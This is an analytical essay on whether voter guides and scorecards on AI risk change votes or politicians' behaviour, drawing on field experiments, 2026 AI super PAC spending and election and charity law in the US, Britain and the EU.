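Voters may react more strongly when a record corrects a belief that matters to them. Todd Rogers and David Nickerson studied this in Oregon's 2008 Senate race. Many voters who supported abortion rights wrongly thought that the Republican incumbent, Gordon Smith, agreed with them. An advocacy group identified such voters and mailed information about Smith's position to a random selection of them. The mail made recipients' beliefs more accurate and reduced their support for Smith.

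The conditions were unusually favorable because the voters already had a firm opinion on abortion, the group knew who these voters were, and the voters were wrong about a politician many of them might have supported. When Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018, their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact in American general elections was zero. They found exceptions when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and campaigners put a lot of effort into finding persuadable voters, as in Oregon.

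An equivalent for AI would be a senator who has promised to block mandatory safety tests, though voters believe the senator favors them. A group could tell only voters who strongly support the tests about the promise. But far fewer voters have firm opinions on frontier AI than on abortion, so the group would have trouble finding enough strong supporters.

### Ratings that voters misread

A rating can mislead even when it is correct. Suppose a voter who opposes abortion learns that Planned Parenthood, which supports abortion rights, gave the voter's representative 100%. The voter should like the representative less. In three studies that used real interest groups and the participants' own representatives, Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz found that many people did not draw this kind of conclusion. They tended to assume that a group that praised their representative shared their own views, which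 the researchers call "heuristic projection". As a result, praise from a group they disagreed with could make the representative look better to them.

The mistake is especially likely when people don't know what the group stands for. Few voters know which side Public First or Leading the Future is on, and both names sound agreeable to almost anyone. Someone who wants very few rules on AI might see that Public First praised a candidate and assume the candidate wants few rules too. Voters can easily make the same mistake with a letter grade that doesn't name a policy.

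In San Francisco, the parties' endorsements helped because most voters knew roughly what Democrats and Republicans wanted. Most voters do not yet know what AI groups want. They can understand a record that names the policy itself, for example "would require independent tests of frontier models before release", without knowing the group's aims.

### Voters who follow their politicians

When voters and their politicians agree on an issue, either may have influenced the other. Suppose a candidate has 100 supporters, half of whom want AI to slow down, as the candidate does. Some months after the candidate's position becomes widely known, about 70% of supporters want a slowdown. Two very different processes could produce this figure:

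| What happened | Supporters afterward | Share who want a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 20 supporters adopted the candidate's view | 100 | 70% |
| 29 supporters who disagreed left | 71 | 70% |

The issue affected votes only in the second case. An ordinary poll cannot distinguish the two cases, so a researcher has to interview the same people before and after.

In the 2012 book *Follow the Leader?*, Gabriel Lenz used panel surveys from several countries to study what happens when an issue becomes prominent and voters learn where politicians stand. Voters rarely switched to a politician who agreed with them. More often, they adopted the view of the politician they already preferred. In the 2000 American presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush and Al Gore argued over investing Social Security money in the stock market, and voters who learned the candidates' positions tended to take their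 own candidate's side.

Lenz also examined the Dutch election of May 1986, held less than a month after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and found little sign that voters moved to parties that shared their view of nuclear power. An AI accident, likewise, might not make AI risk a voting issue. Lenz did find that voters responded to measures of politicians' performance, such as the state of the economy. A government might therefore lose more votes for handling an AI accident badly than for its earlier position on AI risk.

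Panel surveys leave some doubt about cause and effect. Broockman and Daniel Butler reduced that doubt with field experiments, published in 2017, in which state legislators sent randomly chosen constituents official letters explaining their positions. Many constituents then moved toward the legislator's view, even when the letter offered little justification. Those who had disagreed did not think less of the legislator after receiving the letter.

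A record could have the same effect as those letters. A supporter of Senator Thune who reads that he favors guardrails on frontier models might come to favor them too. The record would then change public opinion without helping anyone choose between candidates. This could please people who want strict rules or people who want few, depending on which politicians had the most loyal followers.

### Which results should carry over to AI risk

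The San Francisco result is the most likely to apply, at least in primaries. The party label is useless there, and it reveals little about a politician's view of AI safety anyway. A guide would therefore give voters information that they could not guess. In a general election, a guide has to compete with party loyalty, and most Republicans will not vote for a Democrat because of one entry on frontier AI. (The reverse is equally true.)

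A voter guide can also match people with candidates only on issues where people have opinions. San Franciscans had seen homelessness in their own streets, but few people have thought about whether the government should be able to pause an AI model. Some would answer almost at random, so their matches would not help them choose a candidate.

Voters without a firm view on AI may often adopt a politician's position, since they have little to give up by doing so. But leaders in the same party can disagree about AI, as Trump and Thune did in September 2026, which makes it harder for voters to know whom to follow.

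The experiments in Africa and Latin America apply less directly, since most covered incumbents' performance in countries with very different parties and media. Their most useful lesson is that accurate facts alone are not enough to change voters' opinions. If voters can learn that a mayor misused money without changing their opinion of the mayor, a table of politicians' views on frontier models will probably not change many voters' opinions either.

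### Experiments with politicians' positions on AI

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports an experiment that varied a candidate's position on AI. Almost 6,200 Americans took the survey, which focused on six states, five of them Republican-leaning. Each person read about one candidate for Congress, with a randomly assigned party and one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for data centers' power plants. They then said whether what they had read made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

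Liability for harms to children was popular with supporters of both parties. Support for preemption hurt Republican candidates only in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, and there it hurt them among Trump's own voters too.

Random assignment makes the comparison between the positions fair, but it does not show how many people would change their vote. Toscano and Stone advise taking people's reports about changing their vote "with a grain of salt". Respondents did not have to weigh an opposing candidate or other issues. Someone who is "less likely" to support a Republican because of the candidate's position on preemption may still prefer that Republican to any Democrat.

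The detailed results also come from small groups. Three positions, two candidate parties, two kinds of voters and three kinds of states make 36 combinations. Each would have about 170 respondents if they were spread evenly, and those in Democratic-leaning states probably had fewer because of the survey's focus. The publisher, the Institute for Family Studies, has campaigned against preemption. The report's claim that "absolutely no pro-AI positions" win votes is hard to reconcile with its own finding that Republican-leaning voters in Democratic states favored Republicans who supported preemption.

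None of the three positions concerned catastrophic risk. In the same survey, 69% of voters wanted companies held liable if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, but the experiment did not include a candidate who promised to hold them liable.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, studied what people do after a politician talks about AI. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictitious political statement about AI and automation that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and the rest read none. The statements were about jobs and the economy.

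Without a statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Respondents could then choose one of three petitions on Change.org. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points. Hearing a politician discuss AI therefore changed some opinions but did not make people more willing to act.

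In the experiment, about 43% also said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% of the sample signed one on the website. If voters who tell pollsters that they would vote on AI followed through at the same rate, only about one in fourteen would do so. Unlike signing a petition, switching candidates takes no extra time for most of these people, who will be at the polls anyway, but it means giving up the candidate they would otherwise have preferred.

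Some evidence suggests that technology affects votes less than other economic threats do. According to a summary by Battiston and colleagues, *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?* (Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues, 2024) found that automation and AI did not increase support for candidates who promised to protect workers the way offshoring did. Perhaps people find it harder to blame a machine than a company that moves a factory abroad.

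A better experiment on catastrophic risk would show people two candidates side by side and randomly vary their parties, their plans for the cost of living, and their positions on frontier AI. Respondents would then have to give something up to get the AI policy they wanted. With a simple comparison of two equal groups, the usual rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each is

*n* ≈ 16 *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

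where *p* is the share who choose the candidate and *d* is the difference the researcher wants to detect. If *p* is 0.5, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,600 people per group, and a 2-point difference takes about 10,000. An experiment with a few hundred people that finds no effect would say little about close elections.

### What Alex Bores's defeat can show

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district on June 23, 2026 looked like a natural test of how much voters cared about AI, because Alex Bores had made AI regulation the center of the campaign. NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026) presented the race that way. The industry-backed network Leading the Future spent more than $7 million against Bores, while groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million in support, according to *A New York House primary has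 become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the State Assembly. Lasher had also cosponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports. A voter who wanted strict rules on frontier AI could have chosen either candidate, though they might have preferred Bores because he gave the issue more attention. The result therefore does not show that voters rejected AI safety laws.

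Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, told Axios that Bores had been polling in the single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat. Calvin also thought it significant that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat. A simpler explanation is that the winner supported the same law as Bores.

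Bores gained in the polls, but Lasher gained more. In March, a poll by Leading the Future put Bores at 11% and Lasher at 6%, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. In June, a poll of 416 Democratic voters aged 50 and over by AARP (2026), an organization for older Americans, put Lasher at 32% and Bores at 21%. The polls covered different groups, and the first came from Bores's opponents, so the exact changes mean little. But Lasher's rise shows that a candidate can gain in a crowded race without a backlash against the AI industry.

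Voters also had many other reasons for their choice. Lasher was retiring representative Jerry Nadler's preferred successor and campaigned on experience, housing and affordability, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Nearly half of the older Democrats AARP surveyed named threats to democracy as the issue that mattered most. Isolating the effect of AI as an issue would require knowing how the same district would have voted if Bores had never mentioned it.

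Two Republican primaries in Utah on the same day give mixed evidence about how voters respond to candidates who challenge the AI industry. Doug Fiefia, a state legislator who had refused to drop an AI transparency bill under pressure from the White House, won his state Senate primary. In a U.S. House primary, Karianne Lisonbee attacked Representative Blake Moore for not opposing a huge data center project, and lost. Axios concludes that challenging the AI industry "isn't proving politically toxic". Fiefia's victory supports that modest claim, but it does not show that the AI bill won him votes.

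### What the November results add

Evidence from the general election has the same problem on a larger scale. Newsweek's count of defeated AI boosters and Reason's observation that Democrats who ran ads about data centers did worse both compare candidates who differed in many ways. Candidates who are already losing may try an unusual issue, so the ads could coincide with bad results without causing them.

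Exit polls ask voters for their reasons, but people don't always judge them accurately. A voter who had long ago chosen a Democrat might call data centers a major factor because the Democrat talked about them. Lenz found this pattern, in which voters prefer a candidate before they form an opinion on the issue.

The 41 local ballot measures on data centers are stronger evidence. They had no candidates or party labels, and opponents of data centers won nearly all of them. They show that many people will vote against a data center when the question is on the ballot. But none of the measures were about frontier models, and voting against a nearby building is much easier than abandoning a preferred candidate over a distant danger.

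A panel survey during the 2028 campaign could provide better evidence. Early in the campaign, researchers could ask people for their views on AI, which candidate they prefer, and what they think the candidates' positions on AI are. They could then show a randomly chosen half an accurate record of those positions and interview everyone again after the election. This would let them see how many people learned the candidates' positions, how many changed their vote, and how many instead changed their own views to match their candidate's.

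### How politicians react to being recorded

A record can affect politicians even if hardly any voters read it, because politicians worry about what opponents and journalists might do with it. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tested this during the 2012 campaign with 1,169 state legislators in nine states where PolitiFact had a local partner. They sent one randomly chosen group letters warning that fact-checkers could damage a legislator's reputation and chances of reelection. A second group got a letter that did not mention fact-checking, and a third got nothing.

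Fact-checkers or other critics publicly questioned the accuracy of just over 1% of the legislators who had received the warning, compared with just under 3% of the others. The relative difference is large, but it is based on a few dozen cases at most. The warned legislators may have become more accurate, or they may have said less that anyone could check, which would make a record of their positions less useful.

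Guy Grossman and Kristin Michelitch found a clearer improvement in Uganda, where they and a local organization graded district councilors on their work and randomly chose which councilors' scores to present to constituents. Their 2018 study reported that councilors did more of their job when they knew constituents would see their scores, but only in competitive constituencies, where they were at greater risk of losing their seats. Most seats in the U.S. Congress are safe for one party, so a public record of positions on AI risk might have its strongest effect before the primaries.

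Publicity can also make politicians more timid. In Vietnam, Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran randomly selected 144 of the National Assembly's 493 delegates and had an online newspaper publish profiles of them, with transcripts and scorecards of their questions to ministers. On average, the profiles did not change how delegates behaved. But in provinces where many people used the internet, delegates with profiles asked fewer questions, criticized the government less and were less likely to be reelected.

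Vietnam's Communist Party controls who may run, so delegates had more reason to fear their leaders than their voters. American politicians have more freedom, but they also have to worry about leaders and donors. A Republican who is privately concerned about AI may not want a prominent entry recording that concern while the president calls the danger a hoax. The White House's pressure on Fiefia shows that such worries are justified, though he refused to give in.

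Supporters of regulation face a similar risk from the industry. Brown and colleagues report that Bores warned the spending against him would deter other lawmakers from trying to rein in AI companies. A public list of the lawmakers who most favor regulation is useful to voters who want more of it, but it would also help Leading the Future choose whom to attack. Guardrails Alliance could use a list of opponents in the same way.

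Politicians may respond to a record by changing only what they say, as a dozen Democrats may have done after NOTUS classified them. A milder statement could still matter if voters can later quote it as a commitment. To test whether a record changes policy, a compiler could grade a random half of a state legislature's members publicly and the other half privately, then compare the two groups' votes and bills a year later. Few legislatures vote on frontier AI often enough for this to work yet.

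### Whether public grades harden party lines

Some people worry that grading politicians on AI will help turn it into another issue on which each party automatically opposes the other. Republican voters who see a headline such as "Republicans are far more pro-AI" learn what their party is supposed to think. If they adopt that view, as research by Lenz and by Broockman and Butler suggests they will, Republican politicians who disagree will find it harder to say so. Later grades would then show a wider gap between the parties, partly because of the earlier grades.

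PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes research by Borwein and others suggesting that politicians could easily exploit existing differences in how people view technology policy. AI benefits some groups and harms others, which gives each party a possible constituency.

Battiston and colleagues found the opposite tendency. People who started out hopeful about AI reacted more to the pessimistic statement, and people who started out worried reacted more to the optimistic one, so their opinions moved closer together. But the statements did not come from real party leaders. A speech by Trump or Hakeem Jeffries might push the same people's opinions further apart, because listeners would react to the speaker as well as the argument.

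Events in 2026 do not show that records have had much influence either way. The biggest changes in position followed news about AI, not the publication of a record. If the parties do harden their positions, party leaders' statements are a more likely cause than scorecards because they reach far more people.

Clear party lines would also help voters. If nearly all Democrats supported mandatory tests for frontier models and nearly all Republicans opposed them, a voter could tell a candidate's position from the party listed on the ballot. The main drawback would be that bills with sponsors from both parties, such as the FRONTIER Act, would be harder to write.

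A record's makers can lower the risk with little effort by not leading with party averages. An average of 3.0 for one party and 3.4 for the other makes the parties appear to disagree, even if each has members at both 1 and 5. If the makers list individuals and show the spread within each party alongside any average, a Republican voter worried about AI can find the Republican politicians who share that worry. The makers could test this before publishing by showing some readers a version with party averages and others a version without them, then asking both groups what they think about AI and what they think their party wants.

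## Who runs the records: money, law and impartiality

A record can favor one side without containing a single false entry, because its makers choose the questions, the cut-offs between grades and the names of the categories. Their money and aims can influence all three choices:

| Makers | Examples | Usual support | Likely effect on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups for strict rules | Center for AI Policy, AI Safety Voter Alliance | Donors worried about AI | Questions about safety laws, a high bar for a good grade, names such as "pro-safety" |
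| Groups for light rules | Leading the Future | Investors and AI executives | Questions about growth and China, a low bar for calling someone hostile to AI, names such as "pro-innovation" |
| Journalists | Newsweek, NOTUS | Readers, advertisers or grants | Questions already in the news, cut-offs that produce a contrast, short and vivid names |
| Civic bodies | mySociety, Vote Smart | Grants and donations | Questions with official evidence, cautious cut-offs, dry names |
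| Volunteers | Roe, Amram | Mostly their own time | Questions the maker cares about, cut-offs that one person sets, terms that outsiders may not know |

Caution can make these records less informative. TheyWorkForYou's summaries mostly cover votes with party instructions, so members of the same party look much alike. mySociety has therefore added each MP's signatures to the site, to show what they care about and where they stand in arguments within their party. On a new subject such as frontier AI, signatures may be the only evidence that distinguishes backbenchers.

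### A scorecard with promised votes behind it

The British AI Safety Voter Alliance goes further than most advocacy groups by asking voters to commit to its scorecard in advance. Its *Founding Statement* sets out a pledge with two levels. Voters can promise to vote, or withhold their vote, as the alliance and its scorecard recommend, or make the weaker promise to give the recommendations "substantial weight". Everyone who signs also declares that uncontrolled frontier AI poses potential catastrophic and existential risks. The alliance plans to publish how many people have signed and in which constituencies. Signers can withdraw at any time.

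Even a small bloc could decide a close seat. Suppose 300 people in a constituency take the stronger pledge and would otherwise have split evenly between the two leading candidates. If 240 of them follow the recommendation and the other 60 split evenly, the recommended candidate wins 270 of the 300 votes, a lead of 240. In the 2024 general election, Labour won the London seat of Hendon by 15 votes. Most majorities are in the thousands, though, and nobody knows in advance which seats will be close enough for this to matter.

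Candidates get a grade from A to F, or a question mark if there is too little information. Grades C, B and A indicate increasing agreement with the alliance's principles, which include licenses for advanced systems, mandatory limits on computing power near dangerous thresholds, and powers for regulators to halt unsafe development. A candidate who fears a catastrophe but thinks limits on computing power would not work could therefore get a worse grade than one who shares the fear and supports the limits.

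Grades D to F cover both opposition to effective safety rules and "inadequate engagement" with them. A candidate who has said little could therefore get a D or a question mark. With pledged votes at stake, the alliance would need a firm rule for choosing between them. It promises to publish its data sources and criteria with each release, which would help outsiders check the grades.

The alliance calls its scorecard "non-partisan". This is accurate because the alliance has no ties to a party, but some voters will take the word to mean that the grades are neutral about policy.

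### The super PACs of 2026

Super PACs have far more money than the people who compile records. In the 2026 campaign, those focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures from the writer Molly White that Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports. White's newsletter, Citation Needed, tracks the two main networks. The figures below come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and Citation Needed's *Public First*:

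| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national framework that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Public First Action, a nonprofit with mostly undisclosed donors; Anthropic employees |
| Spending | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races by October 22 |
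| Largest item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |
| Spent supporting Republicans | 50% | 28% |

Andreessen and Horowitz run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. The two networks' totals add up to about $61 million. The rest of the $79 million came from other groups or from Public First's last two weeks of spending.

The totals that the networks announce are a poor guide to what they can spend on elections, because they can include money for nonprofits that mostly do other work. In April, Leading the Future said its whole network had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

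Even readings of the official filings differ. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, reports that Leading the Future received $125 million from its main backers, whereas Citation Needed gives $75 million. The lower figure is more plausible, since Koltai also reports that the committee had paid out about $52 million, and Stan reports that it had just over $20 million left after the election.

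Public First's donors are harder to identify. A super PAC has to name its donors, but a "social welfare" nonprofit, or 501(c)(4), does not. When such a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the filing shows only the nonprofit's name. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors had reached the network's super PACs this way. The money could not have come from Anthropic, which had barred the use of its gift to influence federal elections.

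Koltai's later figures imply a much larger sum. Public First Action gave $15.4 million to the network's Democratic super PAC, $7.9 million to its Republican one and $1 million to a bipartisan one. If the group followed Anthropic's condition, all $24.3 million came from other donors. Anthropic's $40 million may still have helped indirectly by paying for other work, which left more of those donors' money for elections. Candidates who received Public First Action's questionnaire could not find out who most of the group's backers were. Leading the Future names its super PAC's donors, but its nonprofit, Build American AI, keeps its donors secret.

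Koltai's analysis of more than 300 online video advertising campaigns shows that the networks often talked about subjects other than AI. Leading the Future funded an advertisement that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", and another that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the closest Gober's advertisement came to mentioning AI was a reference to technology investment that would "defeat China". Public First's committees also supported a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with advertisements that did not mention AI.

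By CNBC's count, Leading the Future had backed the winner in 25 of 26 completed primaries. But a group can easily get a high success rate by backing favorites. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future modeled itself on. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The makers of a scorecard would make the same mistake if they boasted that most of their A-graded candidates had won.

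### What spending trackers add

A voter who sees an advertisement from "Think Big" or "Jobs and Democracy PAC" learns very little from the name. A spending tracker can show that Think Big belongs to Leading the Future and that Jobs and Democracy PAC belongs to Public First. In 2026 the progressive group Demand Progress launched a tracker called AI Money Watch. According to Demand Progress' *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending*, the site uses Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings to show how much Leading the Future is spending and which candidates it has endorsed.

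When AI Money Watch launched, the three candidates who had benefited most from the industry network it tracks were all Democrats, according to Common Dreams. The site can therefore correct voters who might have expected the network to favor Republicans. But it tracks only that network, so it would show the millions of dollars spent attacking Bores and leave out the larger sum that Public First spent supporting him.

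A volunteer who could find no tracker for ordinary voters built one. It covers both networks and the AI laws at stake, and does not endorse anyone. It relies partly on news reports and other trackers, so it can repeat their mistakes.

Labels and cut-offs matter as much in a spending tracker as in a scorecard. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a program that collects FEC data every six hours, but staff choose which committees count as AI groups. Using Transformer's data, Fortune (2026) reported in June that "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million. That is more than Citation Needed counted for Public First alone four months later, probably because Transformer includes other groups.

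The same two networks also go by very different descriptions:

| Publisher | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | "pro-innovation" | "pro-safety" |
| Axios | "pro-AI" | "AI safeguards" group |
| Citation Needed | "working to head off stricter AI regulation" | "claims to be pushing for stronger AI regulation" |
| Demand Progress | Trying to "kill AI safeguards" | Not tracked |

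Transformer's labels flatter both sides. Citation Needed states one network's aim as fact and the other's as a claim. It explains that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would help its business, but readers who see only the short description might not know why the wording differs.

Some spending is hard to trace even with the filings. The Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, complained to the FEC that two Leading the Future committees had sent over 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies whose addresses are mail centers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). If the complaint is right, voters can see which candidate the money helped but not who made the advertisements. The Tech Oversight Project, another critic of the industry, collects the advertisements themselves, but acknowledges in *Elections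 2026* that its library cannot catch every digital one.

### Why money is not a position

Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress argues that candidates who "take the money" from people opposed to regulation have lost credibility. His suspicion is reasonable, because donors who spend a million dollars on a candidate usually have a reason for choosing that candidate. But a super PAC spends the money itself, so the candidate can't return it and may not have wanted it.

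Donors' aims can also differ from what a voter assumes. Leading the Future's priority is overriding state laws, yet it endorsed the Democrats Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, all of whom have said that AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop*. A voter who inferred from the endorsements that all three oppose regulation would be contradicting what the politicians themselves have said. A network may also back a sure winner just to be on good terms with a future member of Congress, so its support in a safe seat is weaker evidence of the candidate's views than $8 million spent in a contested primary.

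A record should list spending in a separate column and never use it to infer a position that a politician hasn't stated. An entry might read "Leading the Future's committees spent about $1.1 million supporting Torres in 2026", beside Torres's statements and the bills Torres has sponsored. If a later vote contradicts a candidate's promises and matches the donors' wishes, readers will have the evidence in one place.

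### Guides by American charities

American charities that are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose candidates, and can lose their exemption if they do. In Revenue Ruling 78-248, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) applied this ban to four imaginary groups that published voter guides or voting records. Two of its examples are easy to adapt to AI:

| | Permitted guide | Risky guide |
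|---|---|---|
| Maker | A general civic charity | A charity devoted to AI safety |
| Content | Every candidate for governor's answers on schools, taxes, health, AI and other issues | Incumbents' votes on frontier AI only |
| Opinions | None, and the questions show no bias | No endorsements, and the votes are accurate |
| Distribution | The general public | Widely among voters during a campaign |

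A charity takes a risk when it publishes a voter guide on a single issue. In an IRS example, a conservation group published votes on land conservation. The IRS decided that the focus on one issue showed a purpose other than nonpartisan education, even though the guide was factual and endorsed nobody. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to publish a record on AI risk through a charity, since most such records cover a single issue.

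In Revenue Ruling 80-282, the IRS let a charity report how every member of Congress voted on selected issues and mark which votes it agreed with. The charity published the report after each session and did not time it to an election. It sent the report to a few thousand readers, did not mention who was running for re-election, and warned against judging members on a few votes.

Revenue Ruling 2007-41 lists further warning signs, including naming a candidate, approving or disapproving of the candidate's position, publishing close to an election, and stressing an issue that divides the candidates. No single sign is decisive. The IRS also gives an example in which a charity's neutral guide may link to every candidate's campaign website if it treats them all the same way.

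A 501(c)(4) organization may support candidates as long as this is not its main activity, so advocacy groups often publish their grades of politicians through one.

### Election rules in the United States, Britain and the EU

How US federal election law treats a publication depends largely on whether it contains "express advocacy", meaning a clear call to elect or defeat a candidate. In 1978 the group Massachusetts Citizens for Life published a newsletter that urged readers to vote "pro-life" and marked which candidates agreed with the group. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the newsletter was express advocacy, even though it carried a disclaimer saying it did not endorse anyone. A page that listed candidates' grades under the heading "Vote for AI safety" would probably count too.

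Groups can legally publish records of politicians' positions on AI risk, but they must report independent spending on express advocacy for or against a candidate once it passes $250 in a year. They may also question candidates. Under FEC rules, an answer about policy is not by itself illegal coordination, as long as it does not discuss the campaign's plans or needs.

In Britain, the rules depend on whether people could reasonably regard a campaign as intended to influence votes, including votes for or against candidates who hold particular views. A scorecard with voting recommendations would very likely qualify. In the year before the 2024 general election, groups had to register with the Electoral Commission before spending more than £10,000 on such campaigns. A group that campaigned for or against one candidate in a constituency could spend only £700 on it. A volunteer website would usually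 stay below both amounts, but a group that printed leaflets for one close seat could quickly exceed £700. British charities may not support candidates, and the AI Safety Voter Alliance describes itself as non-charitable.

Since October 2025, an EU regulation has required political advertisements to carry a label and a notice that identifies who paid. The definition covers messages designed to influence how people vote, including some that an organization produces itself, so an advocacy group's scorecard could fall under it. Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU rather than comply, so anyone compiling a record there has to reach voters without advertising on their platforms.

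EU data law gives special protection to information about people's political opinions, but makes an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves. Compilers can therefore usually record what politicians have said openly. The exception does not obviously cover a language model's guess about the views of a politician who has said nothing, which is another reason to leave that entry blank.

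The same protection applies to voters who use a matching tool or sign a pledge. Britain has kept nearly identical rules. The safest matching tool calculates the result on the user's device and stores nothing.

### When an entry could be defamatory

In the United States, politicians can win a defamation case over their public conduct only by proving "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This standard protects a publisher who makes an honest mistake, but one who published quotations from an AI model after learning that many were invented would have a much weaker defense. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court held that altered quotations can support a claim if the change materially affects the meaning.

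English law protects publishers less. A politician has to show serious harm to their reputation, and the publisher can then defend the statement as true, as honest opinion, or as a reasonable publication in the public interest. A low grade is normally an opinion, but the honest opinion defense requires the publisher to indicate what the opinion is based on. A "D" next to a quotation and the grading rule is therefore safer than a "D" alone. A false claim that an MP took money to block a safety law would be a statement of fact, and much riskier to publish.

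### Testing the safeguards

Makers can check whether their questions are neutral before they send them. Compare three versions:

| Slant | Question |
|---|---|
| Toward strict rules | Should companies be free to gamble with everyone's lives? |
| Toward light rules | Should officials be able to block American inventions while China races ahead? |
| Neither | Should federal law require independent tests of frontier models before release? |

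Those running a record could show their draft questions to 40 people and ask which side wrote them. If people are only guessing, about 20 should be right, and the chance of 30 or more being right is about one in a thousand. A high score means candidates will probably also notice which side is asking. It does not prove that the wording is slanted, since the choice of topic can also reveal that.

Critics can use a published rubric to regrade the same evidence, but they cannot tell from it which questions the makers decided not to ask. Publishing the rejected questions would help.

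Funding disclosures show readers whose interests to keep in mind, but not how the money has influenced the work. People who work at Anthropic gave about $3.2 million of the $4.9 million that the Public First super PAC raised, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Readers may disagree about whether these donors gave because they understand the danger of AI or to protect their company's business, but they need the donors' names to judge.

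A board with mixed views can catch slanted wording that like-minded people miss. This only works if its members can block a question or a grade, but they may then settle on questions so bland that every candidate says yes. To avoid this, each side could choose some of the questions and let the other side correct the wording. The board could also publish its disagreements over grades.

Equal treatment is the easiest safeguard to verify. Every candidate should get the same questions, deadline and reminders, and the same time spent searching for their statements. The record's makers can publish a log showing this. They can also test a rating rule by applying it to the opposite position. If they rate a candidate as "supports" for one vague remark in favor of safety tests, they have to rate a candidate as "opposes" for an equally vague remark against them.

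### The case for open advocacy

Some advocates reply that these precautions can create a false impression of neutrality. Deciding whether catastrophic risk deserves a record is already a judgment. Voters who know what the AI Safety Voter Alliance wants can follow its grades, ignore them or do the opposite, but they may never notice the choices made in compiling a record that is presented as neutral.

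This argument is persuasive about a group's aims but not about the accuracy of its records. An openly partisan group can still misquote an opponent or search harder for favorable remarks by its allies, so it needs the same dated sources and equally thorough searches as any other group. Openness also works only if voters notice it, so the group has to name the policy in the grade itself, such as "A for supporting licenses for frontier AI", not just in a founding statement.

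Voting advice can also be conditional. In the comparison of British manifestos in 2024, Tucker suggested voting Conservative if you wanted twice as many civil servants with AI skills, and Reform if you wanted a manifesto without AI pledges. A record on catastrophic risk could likewise name the candidates who suit voters who want mandatory safety tests, and those who suit voters who think such tests would do more harm than good.
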